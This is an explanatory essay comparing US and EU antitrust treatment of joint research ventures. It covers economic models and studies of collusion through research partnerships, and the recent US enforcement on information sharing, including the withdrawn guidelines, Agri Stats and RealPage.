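The EU exempts research agreements in advance if they meet fixed conditions. The United States has no such exemption, but its 1984 Act guarantees research partners a milder legal test and, if they file a notice, a smaller penalty.

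| | US 1984 Act | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | A public notice, for the limit on damages | None |
| Size limit for competitors | None | Combined share of 25 percent |
| Required contract terms | None | Access to results and some earlier know-how |
| Promise to do no other research in the field during the project | Outside the Act unless reasonably needed to prevent misappropriation | Exempt |
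| Selling the new product jointly at one price | Outside the Act | Exempt if a joint team or shared agent sells it |
| What a successful plaintiff recovers | Actual loss if the partners filed a notice, otherwise three times the loss | Actual loss |

The last row partly explains why the systems differ. EU law does not multiply damages, so European firms never needed a law to reduce them. They instead face fines of up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, and an exemption protects them from those as well.

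For the battery makers with 22 percent, the European system is clearly better. They know their agreement is lawful unless an authority withdraws the exemption, and a withdrawal would not affect the period before it. In the United States, they could lose under the rule of reason even if they had filed a notice.

The pair with 60 percent would probably prefer American law, because the 1984 Act would cover them too. In the EU they would get no special protection, and if their agreement restricted competition, they would have to prove all four conditions of Article 101(3). The EU offers the most to partners least likely to do harm, while the 1984 Act gives the same protection to partners of any size, which was Wright's main objection to it.

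A venture that operates in both Europe and the United States has to satisfy both laws, which can treat the same clause differently. If the smaller battery makers promise to do no other work on the new chemistry until their project ends, the promise is exempt in Europe but could expose them to treble damages in the United States, even if they have filed a notice.

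## What studies found about joint research and collusion

In the EU, special protection for joint research depends on the partners' size. The case for such a rule depends partly on how often joint research leads competitors to collude. Economists have studied this using mathematical models, laboratory experiments, and the public notices that partners file under the 1984 Act.

### When cooperation leads to more research

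Much of this work builds on the model in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). Two firms make the same product. Each first decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's production costs, but some of the knowledge leaks to its competitor, which economists call a spillover. If one firm does x units of research, its own cost per unit of output falls by x and its competitor's falls by βx, where β is between 0 and 1.

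Before any research, a unit costs A to make. Doing x units of research costs γx²/2, so each further saving is more expensive than the last. The price is a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output. If the firms do x₁ and x₂ units of research and then compete, firm 1 produces

[(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The main result comes from the term with x₂. Firm 2's research lowers firm 1's cost, which helps firm 1, but it lowers firm 2's own cost by more, which makes firm 2 a tougher competitor. The second effect is larger if β is below one half, so firm 2's research reduces firm 1's sales in that case and increases them if β is above one half.

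Firms that choose their research separately ignore what it does to the other firm. Partners that choose it together, to maximize their combined profit, take this into account. Research per firm is then:

- Chosen separately: (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- Chosen together: (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

These are equal when β is one half. Cooperation raises research when β is higher and reduces it when β is lower. The table applies the formulas to two battery makers, with a = 200, A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 2.

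| Leakage | What the firms do | Research per firm | Total output | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8 | Compete on research and output | 17.5 | 87.7 | 112.3 | 1,616 |
| β = 0.8 | Cooperate on research only | 31.3 | 104.2 | 95.8 | 1,736 |
| β = 0.8 | Cooperate on research and output | 37.8 | 84.0 | 116.0 | 2,101 |
| β = 0.2 | Compete on research and output | 26.3 | 87.7 | 112.3 | 1,231 |
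| β = 0.2 | Cooperate on research only | 15.9 | 79.4 | 120.6 | 1,323 |
| β = 0.2 | Cooperate on research and output | 18.3 | 61.0 | 139.0 | 1,524 |

When most of the knowledge leaks (β = 0.8), cooperation on research nearly doubles the amount of research and lowers the price by about 15 percent. When little leaks, the partners do less research and customers pay more. If the partners also collude on output, customers pay more than under full competition in both cases, even though the firms do the most research under this arrangement when most of the knowledge leaks.

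The partners in this model agree on how much research each firm does, but they share no more of the results than would have leaked anyway. In a 1990 erratum to the article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin note that partners usually learn more from each other than outsiders do, and that β can reach 1 in an integrated laboratory. If the battery makers start with β = 0.2 and their joint laboratory raises it to 1, the same formulas show research rising to 40 units per firm and the price falling to 80. Partners who pool their results can therefore help customers even in a field where little leaks. The danger in such a field comes from partners who keep separate laboratories and agree only on how much research to do.

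According to the erratum, the results of basic research tend to leak more than those of developing a specific product. This supports Stockdale's argument that joint research deserves more favourable treatment the further it is from the market.

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their analysis "very partial". In their model, research always succeeds and its timing has no effect, so the model cannot describe the kind of delay the Justice Department alleged in the smog case. The model also has only two firms, so it omits outside competitors who might defeat a plan to slow research.

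### How research partners might come to collude

In the table, when β = 0.8, cooperating on research raises each battery maker's profit by 7 percent, and colluding on output as well would raise it by another 21 percent. The firms therefore have an incentive to collude, but collusion is hard to sustain because each could earn still more by secretly producing more than the other expects. Theorists have asked whether a joint laboratory makes such cheating less likely.

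Several studies found that joint research can make collusion easier. Sovinsky (2022), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, reviews this literature, including a 1995 model by Stephen Martin in which joint research makes it easier to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In such a model, a firm that undercuts its partner risks losing the benefits of the joint research as well as the high price. Other models suggest that sharing results makes the partners' costs more similar, so they can settle on one price more easily, or that a firm can use a joint venture to signal that it is willing to cooperate.

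Not all theoretical models predict that joint research makes collusion easier. Sovinsky cites a 2002 model in which collusion becomes less stable if the partners develop a product jointly, and a 2012 model in which limits on joint ventures do little to prevent collusion if firms can share technology in other ways, such as licensing. Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether joint research leads to collusion in practice.

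### What the filings show

Most of the evidence on American ventures comes from the notices in the Federal Register. The economists Albert Link and Nicholas Vonortas each compiled a database of these notices that other researchers have used. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) uses Vonortas's data and counts 785 ventures registered from 1985 to 1999, or about 52 a year, with 5,755 business participants. Sovinsky, who used Link's data, found that new filings increased until 1993 and then declined.

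These numbers are much larger than the 21 research-only ventures found for 1977 to 1979, but the two counts measure different things. A filing shows that partners wanted the limit on damages, and some of them might have worked together without it. Link and a colleague found that firms were already cooperating informally on research before 1984. The filings also leave out ventures whose members saw no reason to file, which is especially likely for small firms because they have less to fear from an antitrust investigation.

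Partners need not report when a venture ends, so the filings also do not show how long ventures last, and researchers have to guess. Sovinsky assumed each venture ended in the last year a new member joined, which gave an average life of three years.

The notices show that Chevron, Amoco, Exxon and Texaco each took part in more than 70 ventures. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple each joined more than 20, and Intel joined 20. In some industries, competitors that work together in one venture therefore often work together in several others.

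### Effects on research

In a well-known 1996 study, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow examined Sematech, a consortium of leading American chipmakers that the government helped to fund. They estimated that membership led the firms to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. The drop fits the claim that partners save money by not duplicating one another's work. But the spending figure alone can't rule out that the firms also did a smaller amount of useful research, because it doesn't measure what the research produced.

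In 2002, Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara measured results more directly by comparing the patents of Japanese firms before, during and after they took part in government-sponsored consortia. The consortia did better where members had more to learn from one another and where they did basic research, and somewhat worse where members competed more closely in the product market. This broadly agrees with the theory, and it suggests that the ventures that worry antitrust authorities most may also be less productive. Patents don't measure prices, however, and because the Japanese government helped to choose and pay for these projects, the findings may not apply to private ventures.

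### Who stopped joining when confession became easier

Collusion is hard to study directly because researchers see only the cartels that authorities catch. Goeree and Helland used an indirect test in their working paper *Do research joint ventures serve a collusive function?* Goeree later published the finished study under the name Sovinsky.

The test uses a change in the Justice Department's leniency policy, under which the first member of a cartel to confess escapes criminal prosecution. The policy dates from 1978, but few firms used it until the department revised it in 1993. The revision made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and possible after one had begun. Leniency also covered the company's directors, officers and employees. In late 1994 the department let individuals seek leniency on their own. Applications rose from about one a year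 to more than one a month.

Two battery makers that want a joint laboratory only for research have no reason to change their plans under the new policy. If they also hope to use the laboratory to keep prices high, each must now worry that the other will confess first. If many firms stopped joining ventures after the reform, some had probably valued the ventures as a way to collude.

Sovinsky combined filings from 1986 to 2001 with financial data on publicly traded companies. Sovinsky then estimated the probability that each firm would join each available venture in a given year, allowing for factors such as the firm's size, cash, other ventures and expected research spending. The study focused on computers, telecommunications and oil, where research partners often compete and there had been antitrust suits. Because it is hard to say exactly which firms compete with each other, Sovinsky repeated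 the analysis with several definitions of each market.

After the reform, the probability of joining a venture fell by an average of 41 percent among computer and semiconductor makers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms, and 33 percent among oil firms. These averages include only statistically significant estimates, and the estimates range from 21 to 90 percent in the computer industry alone. The probabilities were already low before the reform. In the broadest computer market, a firm had about a 1.1 percent chance of joining any particular venture open to it in a given year, and the reform reduced this by about 0.3 percentage points.

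Sovinsky also measured how much of an industry's strength each venture brought together. The measure is the sum of the members' squared market shares, divided by the same sum for the whole industry. It is one half if two of four equal firms join, and 1 if all four do. Before the reform, computer makers and oil refiners were more likely to join a venture the higher this number was, but afterwards it made little difference. That pattern is better evidence of collusion than the overall decline, because a general loss of interest in joint research would not obviously affect the most powerful ventures more.

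Long-distance telephone companies did not fit the pattern. They joined fewer ventures after the reform but still preferred the powerful ones. Sovinsky attributes this to their unusual market, in which AT&T, MCI and Sprint had more than 80 percent of sales and continued to join ventures together.

### How far the leniency test can be trusted

The study's main weakness is that the reform applied to every firm at once, leaving no unaffected group to compare against. Sovinsky warns that other events in the mid-1990s, such as the dot-com boom and changes in the telephone industry, could explain part of the decline. The study also uses different dates for different industries, which makes it easier to find an effect. Telecommunications firms seemed to react to the 1993 reform, while computer and oil firms reacted only after the department extended leniency to individuals and fines had begun to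 rise.

Sovinsky checked for this by pretending that the reform had happened in other nearby years. These false dates produced no fall in joining, except for a fall of about 2 percent in the broadest telecommunications market. The result is more striking because the 1993 extension of the Act to joint production should have increased filings.

The result is much weaker when the sample covers all industries instead of the three chosen ones. In that sample, the reform reduced the probability of joining a venture by only 1.5 to 4 percent, or 2 to 5.5 percent for ventures between competitors. With a different measure of the ventures' market power, the reform slightly increased the probability. Sovinsky prefers the separate industry results because researchers cannot define markets well in a sample of all industries. But if joint research were a common cover for collusion across the economy, the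 wider sample should probably have shown a larger fall.

The test also assumes that only firms interested in collusion had reason to react, but honest firms may have reacted too. Criminal fines rose sharply in these years, and a cautious lawyer might have advised a client to avoid regular meetings with competitors, whatever their purpose. If so, part of the decline would be useful research that never happened.

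Evidence from known cartels is also inconclusive. Samsung, Infineon, Hynix and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines. Micron also took part but avoided fines by applying for leniency. Sovinsky notes that these companies had belonged to various research ventures, including Sematech. But large chipmakers join many ventures, so their membership does not show that they arranged the cartel in those ventures.

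### What happened to partners' market shares

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts looked instead at how the partners' market share changed. Suppose that two battery makers produce 60 of every 100 cells sold. If they use their joint laboratory to collude, they cut their output to raise the price, perhaps to 50 cells. Their competitors respond to the higher price by producing more, but the increase is smaller than the partners' cut, say from 40 to 45. The partners' share falls from 60 to about 53 percent, and customers have fewer cells to buy. If the laboratory instead makes production cheaper, the partners sell more and their share rises.

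A falling share therefore suggests that collusion has outweighed any savings. A steady or rising share does not rule out collusion, because the savings may have had a larger effect. The clue also fails if the whole industry colludes, since no outsiders are left to gain share.

Duso and colleagues matched 1,013 of the participants to financial data and compared them with almost 9,600 firms in the same industries that had joined no venture. The study followed their market shares from 1986 to 1999, allowing for past share, research spending and conditions in the industry. To deal with the possibility that successful firms are more likely to join in the first place, it also used earlier patents and size to predict which firms would join. These are the results in the working paper, measured over three years:

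| Type of participation | Change in market share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any venture | +0.2, not significant |
| Ventures with no competitor | +3.4 |
| Ventures with at least one competitor | −0.2, not significant |
| Small network of competitors | +0.4, not significant |
| Medium network of competitors | −0.9 |
| Large network of competitors | −2.8 |

In this study, a firm's network is the share of its competitors that it meets in at least one venture. Chevron's network in 1999 included 9 of its 31 competitors, or 29 percent, although no single venture included more than 5 of them. In the "large" group, the average network covered 39 percent of the industry.

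One study found that joint research between competitors did not lower their market shares on average. Firms connected to many competitors did lose market share, and the study estimates that these losses begin when a firm's network includes about 18 percent of its competitors. Of 678 firms that had joined a venture with a competitor, 198 were above that level at some point. In 1991, 16 of the 34 firms in the computer industry were above it.

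Large groups are hard to manage, which might also cause partners to lose market share. Duso and colleagues tested this by looking at firms with many partners that were not competitors. Those firms gained market share, so size alone does not seem to explain the losses.

These estimates are rough. The 18 percent threshold is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and even the gain from ventures without competitors has a wide margin of error. The study also assigns all of a company's domestic sales to its main line of business and treats every firm with the same industry code as a competitor. The typical code contains 34 firms, many more than usually compete in a real market.

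Firms may also form large networks because they are already in trouble. Companies losing to Japanese competitors, for example, could have kept losing market share after joining a venture even without collusion. The study accounts for past trends, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it. The published version, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), keeps the main conclusion that large networks of direct competitors encourage collusion.

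### An experiment with student sellers

Laboratory experiments avoid many of these problems because the researcher sets the costs and sees every price. In *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, Suetens (2008) had 114 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands act as competing sellers in an experiment based on the d'Aspremont and Jacquemin model. Each student faced the same anonymous competitor for 35 rounds, setting a price every round and a level of research spending every five rounds. Students earned between €11.50 and €30.50, depending on their profits.

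Only some pairs could sign a binding contract on research, and no pair could discuss prices or sign a contract on them. Suetens ran each version both with no leakage and with complete leakage. Standard theory predicts that the students will compete on price in every case, because they know when the game ends and a research contract does not commit anyone to a price.

With no leakage, the average price was 94.3 among pairs without contracts and 103.2 among pairs that could sign them. With complete leakage, it was 93.5 in both groups, even though the pairs that could sign contracts had lower costs. They did much more research, 17.4 units on average against 10.6, which reduced their costs. Under full competition, their price should also have been about 10 lower.

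Suetens's formulas give the competitive and collusive prices for any amount of research, so the groups can be compared. The average price was about a fifth of the way from the competitive to the collusive price when students could not sign research contracts, and more than a third of the way when they could. These proportions were almost the same with and without leakage. Suetens found significantly more price collusion in rounds with a research contract than in rounds without one or among pairs that never had the option.

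The comparison with pairs that never had the option is the more convincing of the two. Students chose whether to sign, so those who did may have been more trusting to begin with, and trust would also help them keep prices high.

The experiment shows that cooperation on research can encourage cooperation on prices even when people cannot talk, but not how often this happens in business. Collusion may have been easier for the students than for real companies because they faced no fines or prison sentences and each had only one competitor. Other experiments have found that collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. But real research partners have employees who meet regularly and can talk, which may make collusion easier for them than it was for the students.

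### Where the studies disagree

The findings conflict most clearly for semiconductors. Sovinsky found some of the largest effects there, with the probability of joining a venture falling by 57 to 90 percent among makers of memory chips and microprocessors. But a 2007 study by Klaus Gugler and Ralph Siebert, cited by Duso and colleagues, found that research partners in the same industry gained about half a percentage point of market share, which suggests lower costs and more output.

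Both findings could be correct. Sovinsky's test concerns why firms join a venture, while market shares reflect what happens to their sales afterward. A chipmaker might value a venture partly because it makes collusion easier and still produce more because the research cuts its costs so much. Duso and colleagues point out that this would be awkward for the law. Collusion on price is illegal per se, even if the accompanying research leaves customers better off.

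Neither field study used data on the prices customers paid, and neither can show that any particular venture colluded. But both found that the risk of collusion is greater when partners make up a large part of their industry. Sovinsky proposes that authorities look more closely at ventures in concentrated industries and develop a rule of thumb based on the partners' combined strength, as they do for mergers. This would bring American practice closer to the EU's 25 percent limit.

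The work on networks suggests that limiting each venture may not be enough. An authority that reviewed Chevron's ventures one at a time would never have seen more than 5 of Chevron's competitors together, and might have approved every venture. US officials could look for such networks without new powers, because they already receive the membership lists of all registered ventures.

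## How US enforcers have treated information sharing, and the guidelines withdrawn in 2024

Research partners learn a lot about each other's business, even if they never discuss prices. The 1984 Act protects an exchange of commercial information only if the joint research reasonably requires it, and ordinary antitrust law governs other exchanges. For about thirty years, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told firms which exchanges they would normally not challenge. The agencies withdrew that advice in 2023 and 2024 and have not yet replaced it.

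### How sharing information can restrain trade

If competitors raise their prices together, evidence that they told each other their plans can help prove that they agreed to do it. A plaintiff can also challenge the exchange of information itself, because a promise to share data is an agreement and can reduce competition even if nobody agrees on prices. The government has rarely brought cases on this theory, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026).

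The Department of Justice's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), a set of court papers about meat processors, explains that firms compete less when they can easily observe each other's prices, output and costs. Suppose two battery makers each sell 10 million cells a year for $100 each. A cell costs $80 to make, so each firm earns $200 million. One considers cutting its price to $95, which would win 5 million sales from the other. If the other notices only at the end of the year, the firm that cut its price earns $225 million. But if both receive a weekly report on each other's prices, the competitor matches the cut at once, no customers switch, and the first firm earns only $150 million, so it will probably keep its price at $100.

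The department described another harm that matters for research. A firm that sees how an efficient competitor runs its factory can lower its own costs by copying the methods, but the competitor then gets less reward for inventing them.

Sharing can benefit customers too. A manufacturer that learns it uses twice as much energy as the industry average has a reason to make its factory more efficient, and buyers who can see market prices can bargain better. US courts therefore usually judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason.

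### What the courts look at

The Supreme Court drew a basic distinction between illegal and legal information sharing in two trade association cases in the 1920s. In 1921 it ruled against an arrangement in which hundreds of hardwood mills reported their individual sales to an association, which sent the details to every member and urged members not to produce too much. In 1925 it allowed makers of maple flooring to exchange average costs and summaries of past sales, which their association also gave to the trade press and the government.

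The exchange in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) was much less organized. Eighteen companies supplied about 90 percent of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern United States. Sometimes one of them asked a competitor what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer. The competitor usually answered and expected the same in return. The companies had not agreed to stick to any price. A company that learned a competitor's price usually matched it but sometimes went lower.

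The Court held that this violated Section 1. The boxes were all alike, fairly few firms sold most of them, and customers bought from whoever was cheapest. The majority reasoned that in such a market, a seller who knows a competitor's price will tend to match it, when it might otherwise have quoted a lower one. Three justices dissented, pointing out that it was easy to start making boxes, that the number of manufacturers in the region had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years, and that the government had not shown any effect on prices.

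*Container* left it unclear whether exchanging prices was illegal per se. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court said it was not, because such exchanges sometimes make a market more competitive. The case was a criminal prosecution of plasterboard makers, the eight largest of which had about 94 percent of national sales. The companies telephoned each other to check what they were offering particular customers. They said they needed to because the law on price discrimination let them give one customer a special discount only to meet a competitor's offer. The Court did not accept this as a general excuse for the calls. It said judges should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and that current prices are the most dangerous information to share.

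Employers can break the same rules by sharing pay information. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies that allegedly employed 80 to 90 percent of the industry's managers, engineers and other professional staff. According to the complaint, the companies surveyed one another's salaries, paid a consultant to process the results, and met regularly to discuss them. A trial court dismissed the case, but the Second Circuit revived it in an opinion by then-Judge Sonia Sotomayor. The companies had allegedly shared current salaries and budgets for future raises, and some figures combined data from as few as three companies. Employees could not see the survey, so they could not use it to negotiate higher pay.

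These cases suggest the following guide, here applied to battery makers:

| | Less risky | More risky |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | Test results on a common material | Prices, output, costs or launch plans |
| Age | Sales from two years ago | This week's prices or next year's plans |
| Detail | An average of many firms | Figures for one firm or factory |
| Who sees it | Anyone, including customers | Only the competitors |
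| Market | Many sellers of varied products | A few sellers of similar products |

No single factor in the table decides a case. The department warns that even averages can be harmful, and that information several months old may still be current if customers renew their contracts only once a year. It also counts accuracy as a danger. Firms can rely more on figures that an outside auditor has checked against everyone's accounts than on what a competitor, who may be lying, tells them over the telephone.

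### The safety zone for health care surveys

A hospital planning a survey of nurses' pay wants to know in advance whether it will get into trouble. The Justice Department and the FTC addressed such questions in policy statements on health care, which they first issued in 1993 and last revised in 1996. The sixth statement created a "safety zone", a type of safe harbour, for surveys of prices, costs and pay. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge a survey that met these conditions:

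- A third party, such as a consultant, a university or a trade association, ran it.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic, none of them accounted for more than 25 percent of it, and nobody could work out what any one provider charged or paid.

Suppose five hospitals employ 300, 250, 200, 150 and 100 nurses, and a consultant wants to publish the average wage of all 1,000. The largest hospital accounts for 30 percent of the average, so the survey falls outside the safety zone. If a sixth hospital with 200 nurses joins, the largest accounts for exactly 25 percent of the new total, and the survey qualifies.

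The safety zone did not cover future prices, and an industry with only four producers could not meet its conditions. Even so, businesses outside health care designed their surveys to fit it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) quotes an antitrust expert who says lawyers in many industries relied on the sixth statement for nearly three decades, even more than on the agencies' general guidelines for competitors.

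### The 2000 guidelines

The agencies issued those general guidelines, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, in April 2000. They covered joint research, joint production, joint selling and most other projects between competitors, except those the agencies would review as mergers.

The agencies regarded most joint research as good for competition. They worried mainly that partners with few competitors might slow the work down. If a project raised this concern, they asked how able and willing the partners still were to compete with each other and with the venture. A partner is more likely to compete if it is free to run its own projects, keeps the equipment and patents it needs, and has only a small financial stake in the venture. The agencies also considered who made the venture's decisions, how long it would last, and whether the partners had safeguards against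 sharing sensitive information.

One of the guidelines' two safety zones protected a collaboration if the partners and their venture together had no more than 20 percent of each market the collaboration might affect. That zone did not cover agreements that were illegal per se or so plainly harmful that the agencies would challenge them without studying the market in detail.

The other safety zone covered competition in research, where sales figures are often useless. The agencies would not challenge a collaboration over its effect on research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. An effort counted if the organization behind it had both the specialized assets and the incentive to do closely similar research. The agencies would consider the organization's funding, skilled staff, patents and ability to bring a product to market, among other things.

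Suppose two battery makers with a combined 60 percent of the market want to develop a new chemistry together, while a chemical company and two foreign manufacturers are each working on something similar. The partners could have used the safety zone for research, since three competing efforts would remain. But their market share was far above the 20 percent limit, so the agencies could still have challenged the project's effect on sales of existing cells. Two partners with a combined 22 percent would also have exceeded that limit, although they would meet the European Union's limit of 25 percent. The British rule that partners must identify three competing research efforts closely resembles the American rule from 2000.

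With these safety zones, the agencies gave research ventures a safe harbour based on their size, which Congress had not seriously considered in 1984. It was weaker than a statute because the agencies were describing only how they would use their own powers. Courts did not have to follow the guidelines, and a customer could still sue partners with 15 percent of the market. Partners could reduce that risk by also filing a notice under the 1984 Act.

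### Sharing information about cyberattacks

To defend against hackers, companies need to share information that is recent, detailed and often secret. If an electricity company finds malicious software on its network and describes it to others, they can look for it the same day. A three-month delay would make the warning useless. But competitors can learn almost nothing about the company's prices or plans from a description of the malware.

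The Justice Department relied on this difference in October 2000, in a business review letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for the electricity industry. The institute wanted energy companies to exchange information about good security practices and about the weaknesses and threats they had found. The companies would discuss only their physical and computer security. They would not exchange prices or other sensitive company information, or recommend for or against any supplier's products. That last promise kept the program from becoming a boycott, or a way to damage a disfavoured supplier, as the boiler committee had damaged Hydrolevel. The department said that it did not intend to challenge the plan, and that the plan might help competition if it reduced the cost of security and consumers shared in the savings.

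In April 2014 the two agencies extended this reasoning to all industries in a joint policy statement. They said that information about cyber threats is usually very technical and quite different from prices, output or business plans, and that properly designed sharing is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

Many companies still wanted a law, because a policy statement cannot stop a private lawsuit. Congress passed one in 2015, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the Act, private companies do not violate the antitrust laws by exchanging a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure for cybersecurity purposes, or by helping one another prevent or investigate an attack. An indicator is information needed to identify a threat, such as a flaw in a program or a method of getting past a security control. The Act does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges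 of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

The 2015 Act thus protects companies more than the 1984 Act does, though for a much narrower range of conduct. A research venture that has filed a notice under the 1984 Act can still lose under the rule of reason and pay damages, whereas companies that share only what the 2015 Act covers have not violated the antitrust laws. The 2015 Act also shields companies from other kinds of lawsuits over the sharing and exempts what they give the government from public disclosure.

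Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years, and its protections have lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). In September 2026 Congress extended the protections to December 11 in a temporary funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

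In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the information sharing law for ten years, arguing that defenders must share information faster because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defence bill includes such a renewal but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will support a long renewal only if Congress also restricts how officials may pressure social media companies over users' speech.

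The lapses offer a rough test of how much the exemption matters. Michael Daniel, who leads an organization through which security companies share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term law, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Companies with established programs may have kept sharing because they also trusted the agencies' assurances from 2000 and 2014. The lapses were also short, so companies had little reason to dismantle programs they expected Congress to protect again.

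Daniel also wants Congress to update the law's definitions to clearly cover distillation attacks, in which someone trains an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. A 2026 AI security bill follows the model of the 2015 Act.

### The withdrawals of 2023 and 2024

The Justice Department withdrew the health care statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Both agencies considered the statements outdated, and the department also called them too permissive about information sharing. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's Antitrust Division, explained in a speech that pricing software can find patterns in old data, so a three-month delay may no longer make the data harmless. Mekki also said that a third party that collects competitors' figures and recommends prices may make coordination easier, although the safety zone had treated a third party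 as a safeguard.

On December 11, 2024, six weeks before President Biden left office, the agencies also withdrew the 2000 guidelines. According to Hogan Lovells' *The FTC and DOJ seek public comment on antitrust guidance*, the agencies said in a joint statement that the guidelines did not reflect the "evolution" of Supreme Court and appeals court decisions since 2000, used outdated analytical methods, and no longer fitted how companies do business. They offered no replacement and, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*, encouraged businesses to review the statutes and case law.

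The FTC approved the withdrawal by three votes to two. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two Republicans who voted against it, agreed that the guidelines might need revision but objected to withdrawing them without replacing them, particularly so soon before a new administration.

The majority was right that the law had changed. The Supreme Court decided *Dagher*, *American Needle*, *American Express* and *Alston* after 2000, and the guidelines mentioned none of them. But none of those decisions makes joint research by partners with 15 percent of a market more dangerous. The agencies could have kept the safety zones for research and market share while withdrawing their guidance on information sharing.

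The withdrawal did not make any conduct illegal, because the agencies cannot change Section 1 by issuing or withdrawing guidance. Partners that would have qualified for a safety zone would probably still win under the rule of reason. But they have lost the agencies' promise not to challenge them, and their lawyers now have to base their advice on an analysis of the market. This burdens small ventures most, because they could once have settled the question with a market share figure.

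### Agri Stats

In September 2023, the Justice Department brought its main case about information exchange, against Agri Stats, an Indiana company that sells reports to meat processors. Six states later joined the case. Agri Stats took data on prices, costs and output directly from the processors' accounting systems, checked them, converted them to common measures, and sent the processors detailed reports on chicken, pork and turkey. Its weekly reports used data 6 to 13 days old and showed each processor how its price for a particular cut compared with the national average, how it ranked against competitors, and how much more it would earn by charging the average.

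A processor near the bottom of the ranking knew it could safely raise its price because most of its customers' other suppliers already charged more. According to the complaint, one pork executive summarized Agri Stats' consulting advice as "Just raise your price." The company refused to sell the reports to supermarkets, restaurants, farmers or workers, who could have used them to bargain.

The department also hired an economist, Marc Rysman, to study the reports' effects. If the processors had used the reports to compete, they should have lowered prices that the reports showed to be high about as often as they raised prices shown to be low. Rysman found that they were nearly twice as likely to raise a low price as to lower a high one. He could also measure what happened without the pork and turkey reports, which Agri Stats had suspended in late 2019 because of private lawsuits. After allowing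 for other influences, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent. The price of bacon rose by more than 20 percent after Agri Stats began reporting on it and fell by about 8.6 percent after it stopped.

These effects are large, but Rysman was the government's expert, and the results were never tested at trial. The pork and turkey reports also stopped only months before the pandemic disrupted meat production, which makes their effect hard to isolate. The bacon result is more convincing because prices moved in opposite directions when the reports began and when they ended. Agri Stats argued that the government had no evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market, and compared its reports to ordinary benchmarking, which helps firms find and fix inefficiencies. The judge declined to decide the case without a trial.

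The parties announced a settlement on May 7, 2026, shortly before what WilmerHale describes as the first federal enforcement trial about information exchange in decades. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Agri Stats to End Exchange of Competitively Sensitive Information* lists the terms, which need the court's approval. Agri Stats must stop selling its price reports and stop reporting production, cost and labour data for individual companies or factories. It must offer nearly everything else to any interested American buyer on reasonable terms. WilmerHale adds that the remaining data must be at least 45 days old on average, and that any data reflecting decisions about how much to produce must relate to decisions made at least 90 days earlier.

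The old safety zone would not have protected Agri Stats. Even its monthly reports used data only 30 to 60 days old, and some of its price comparisons covered just two processors. The government could therefore have brought the same case without withdrawing the health care statements. In one respect the settlement is more lenient than those statements, which required all data to be more than three months old. The department may have accepted fresher data because customers will be able to buy the reports too and nobody will see figures for a single company.

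### RealPage and pricing software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, and that the software used one landlord's data to recommend rents to others, so the landlords did not need to read each other's figures. In January 2025 the department added six large landlords to the case, according to its *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025).

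RealPage settled in November 2025. Under the proposed terms, the software may use only the landlord's own data and public information when it recommends a rent, according to Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*. RealPage may still train its models on competitors' private data that are at least 12 months old. Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025) notes that RealPage may not report rental prices to its customers for any area smaller than a state. RealPage paid no penalty, and the settlement contains no finding of wrongdoing.

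The department's reasoning about recency explains why the 12-month rule is far stricter than the 45-day average for Agri Stats. Leases usually fix rents for a year, so a six-month-old lease still shows what a landlord is charging, while a six-month-old price for chicken breasts is out of date. If the battery makers sold their cells under three-year contracts, a survey of last year's prices could be just as sensitive as one of this week's rents.

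The American Antitrust Institute, a research group that favours strong enforcement, asked in its comments to the court how the settlement would stop RealPage from helping landlords coordinate, since the software can still recommend rents above the market level (AAI, 2026).

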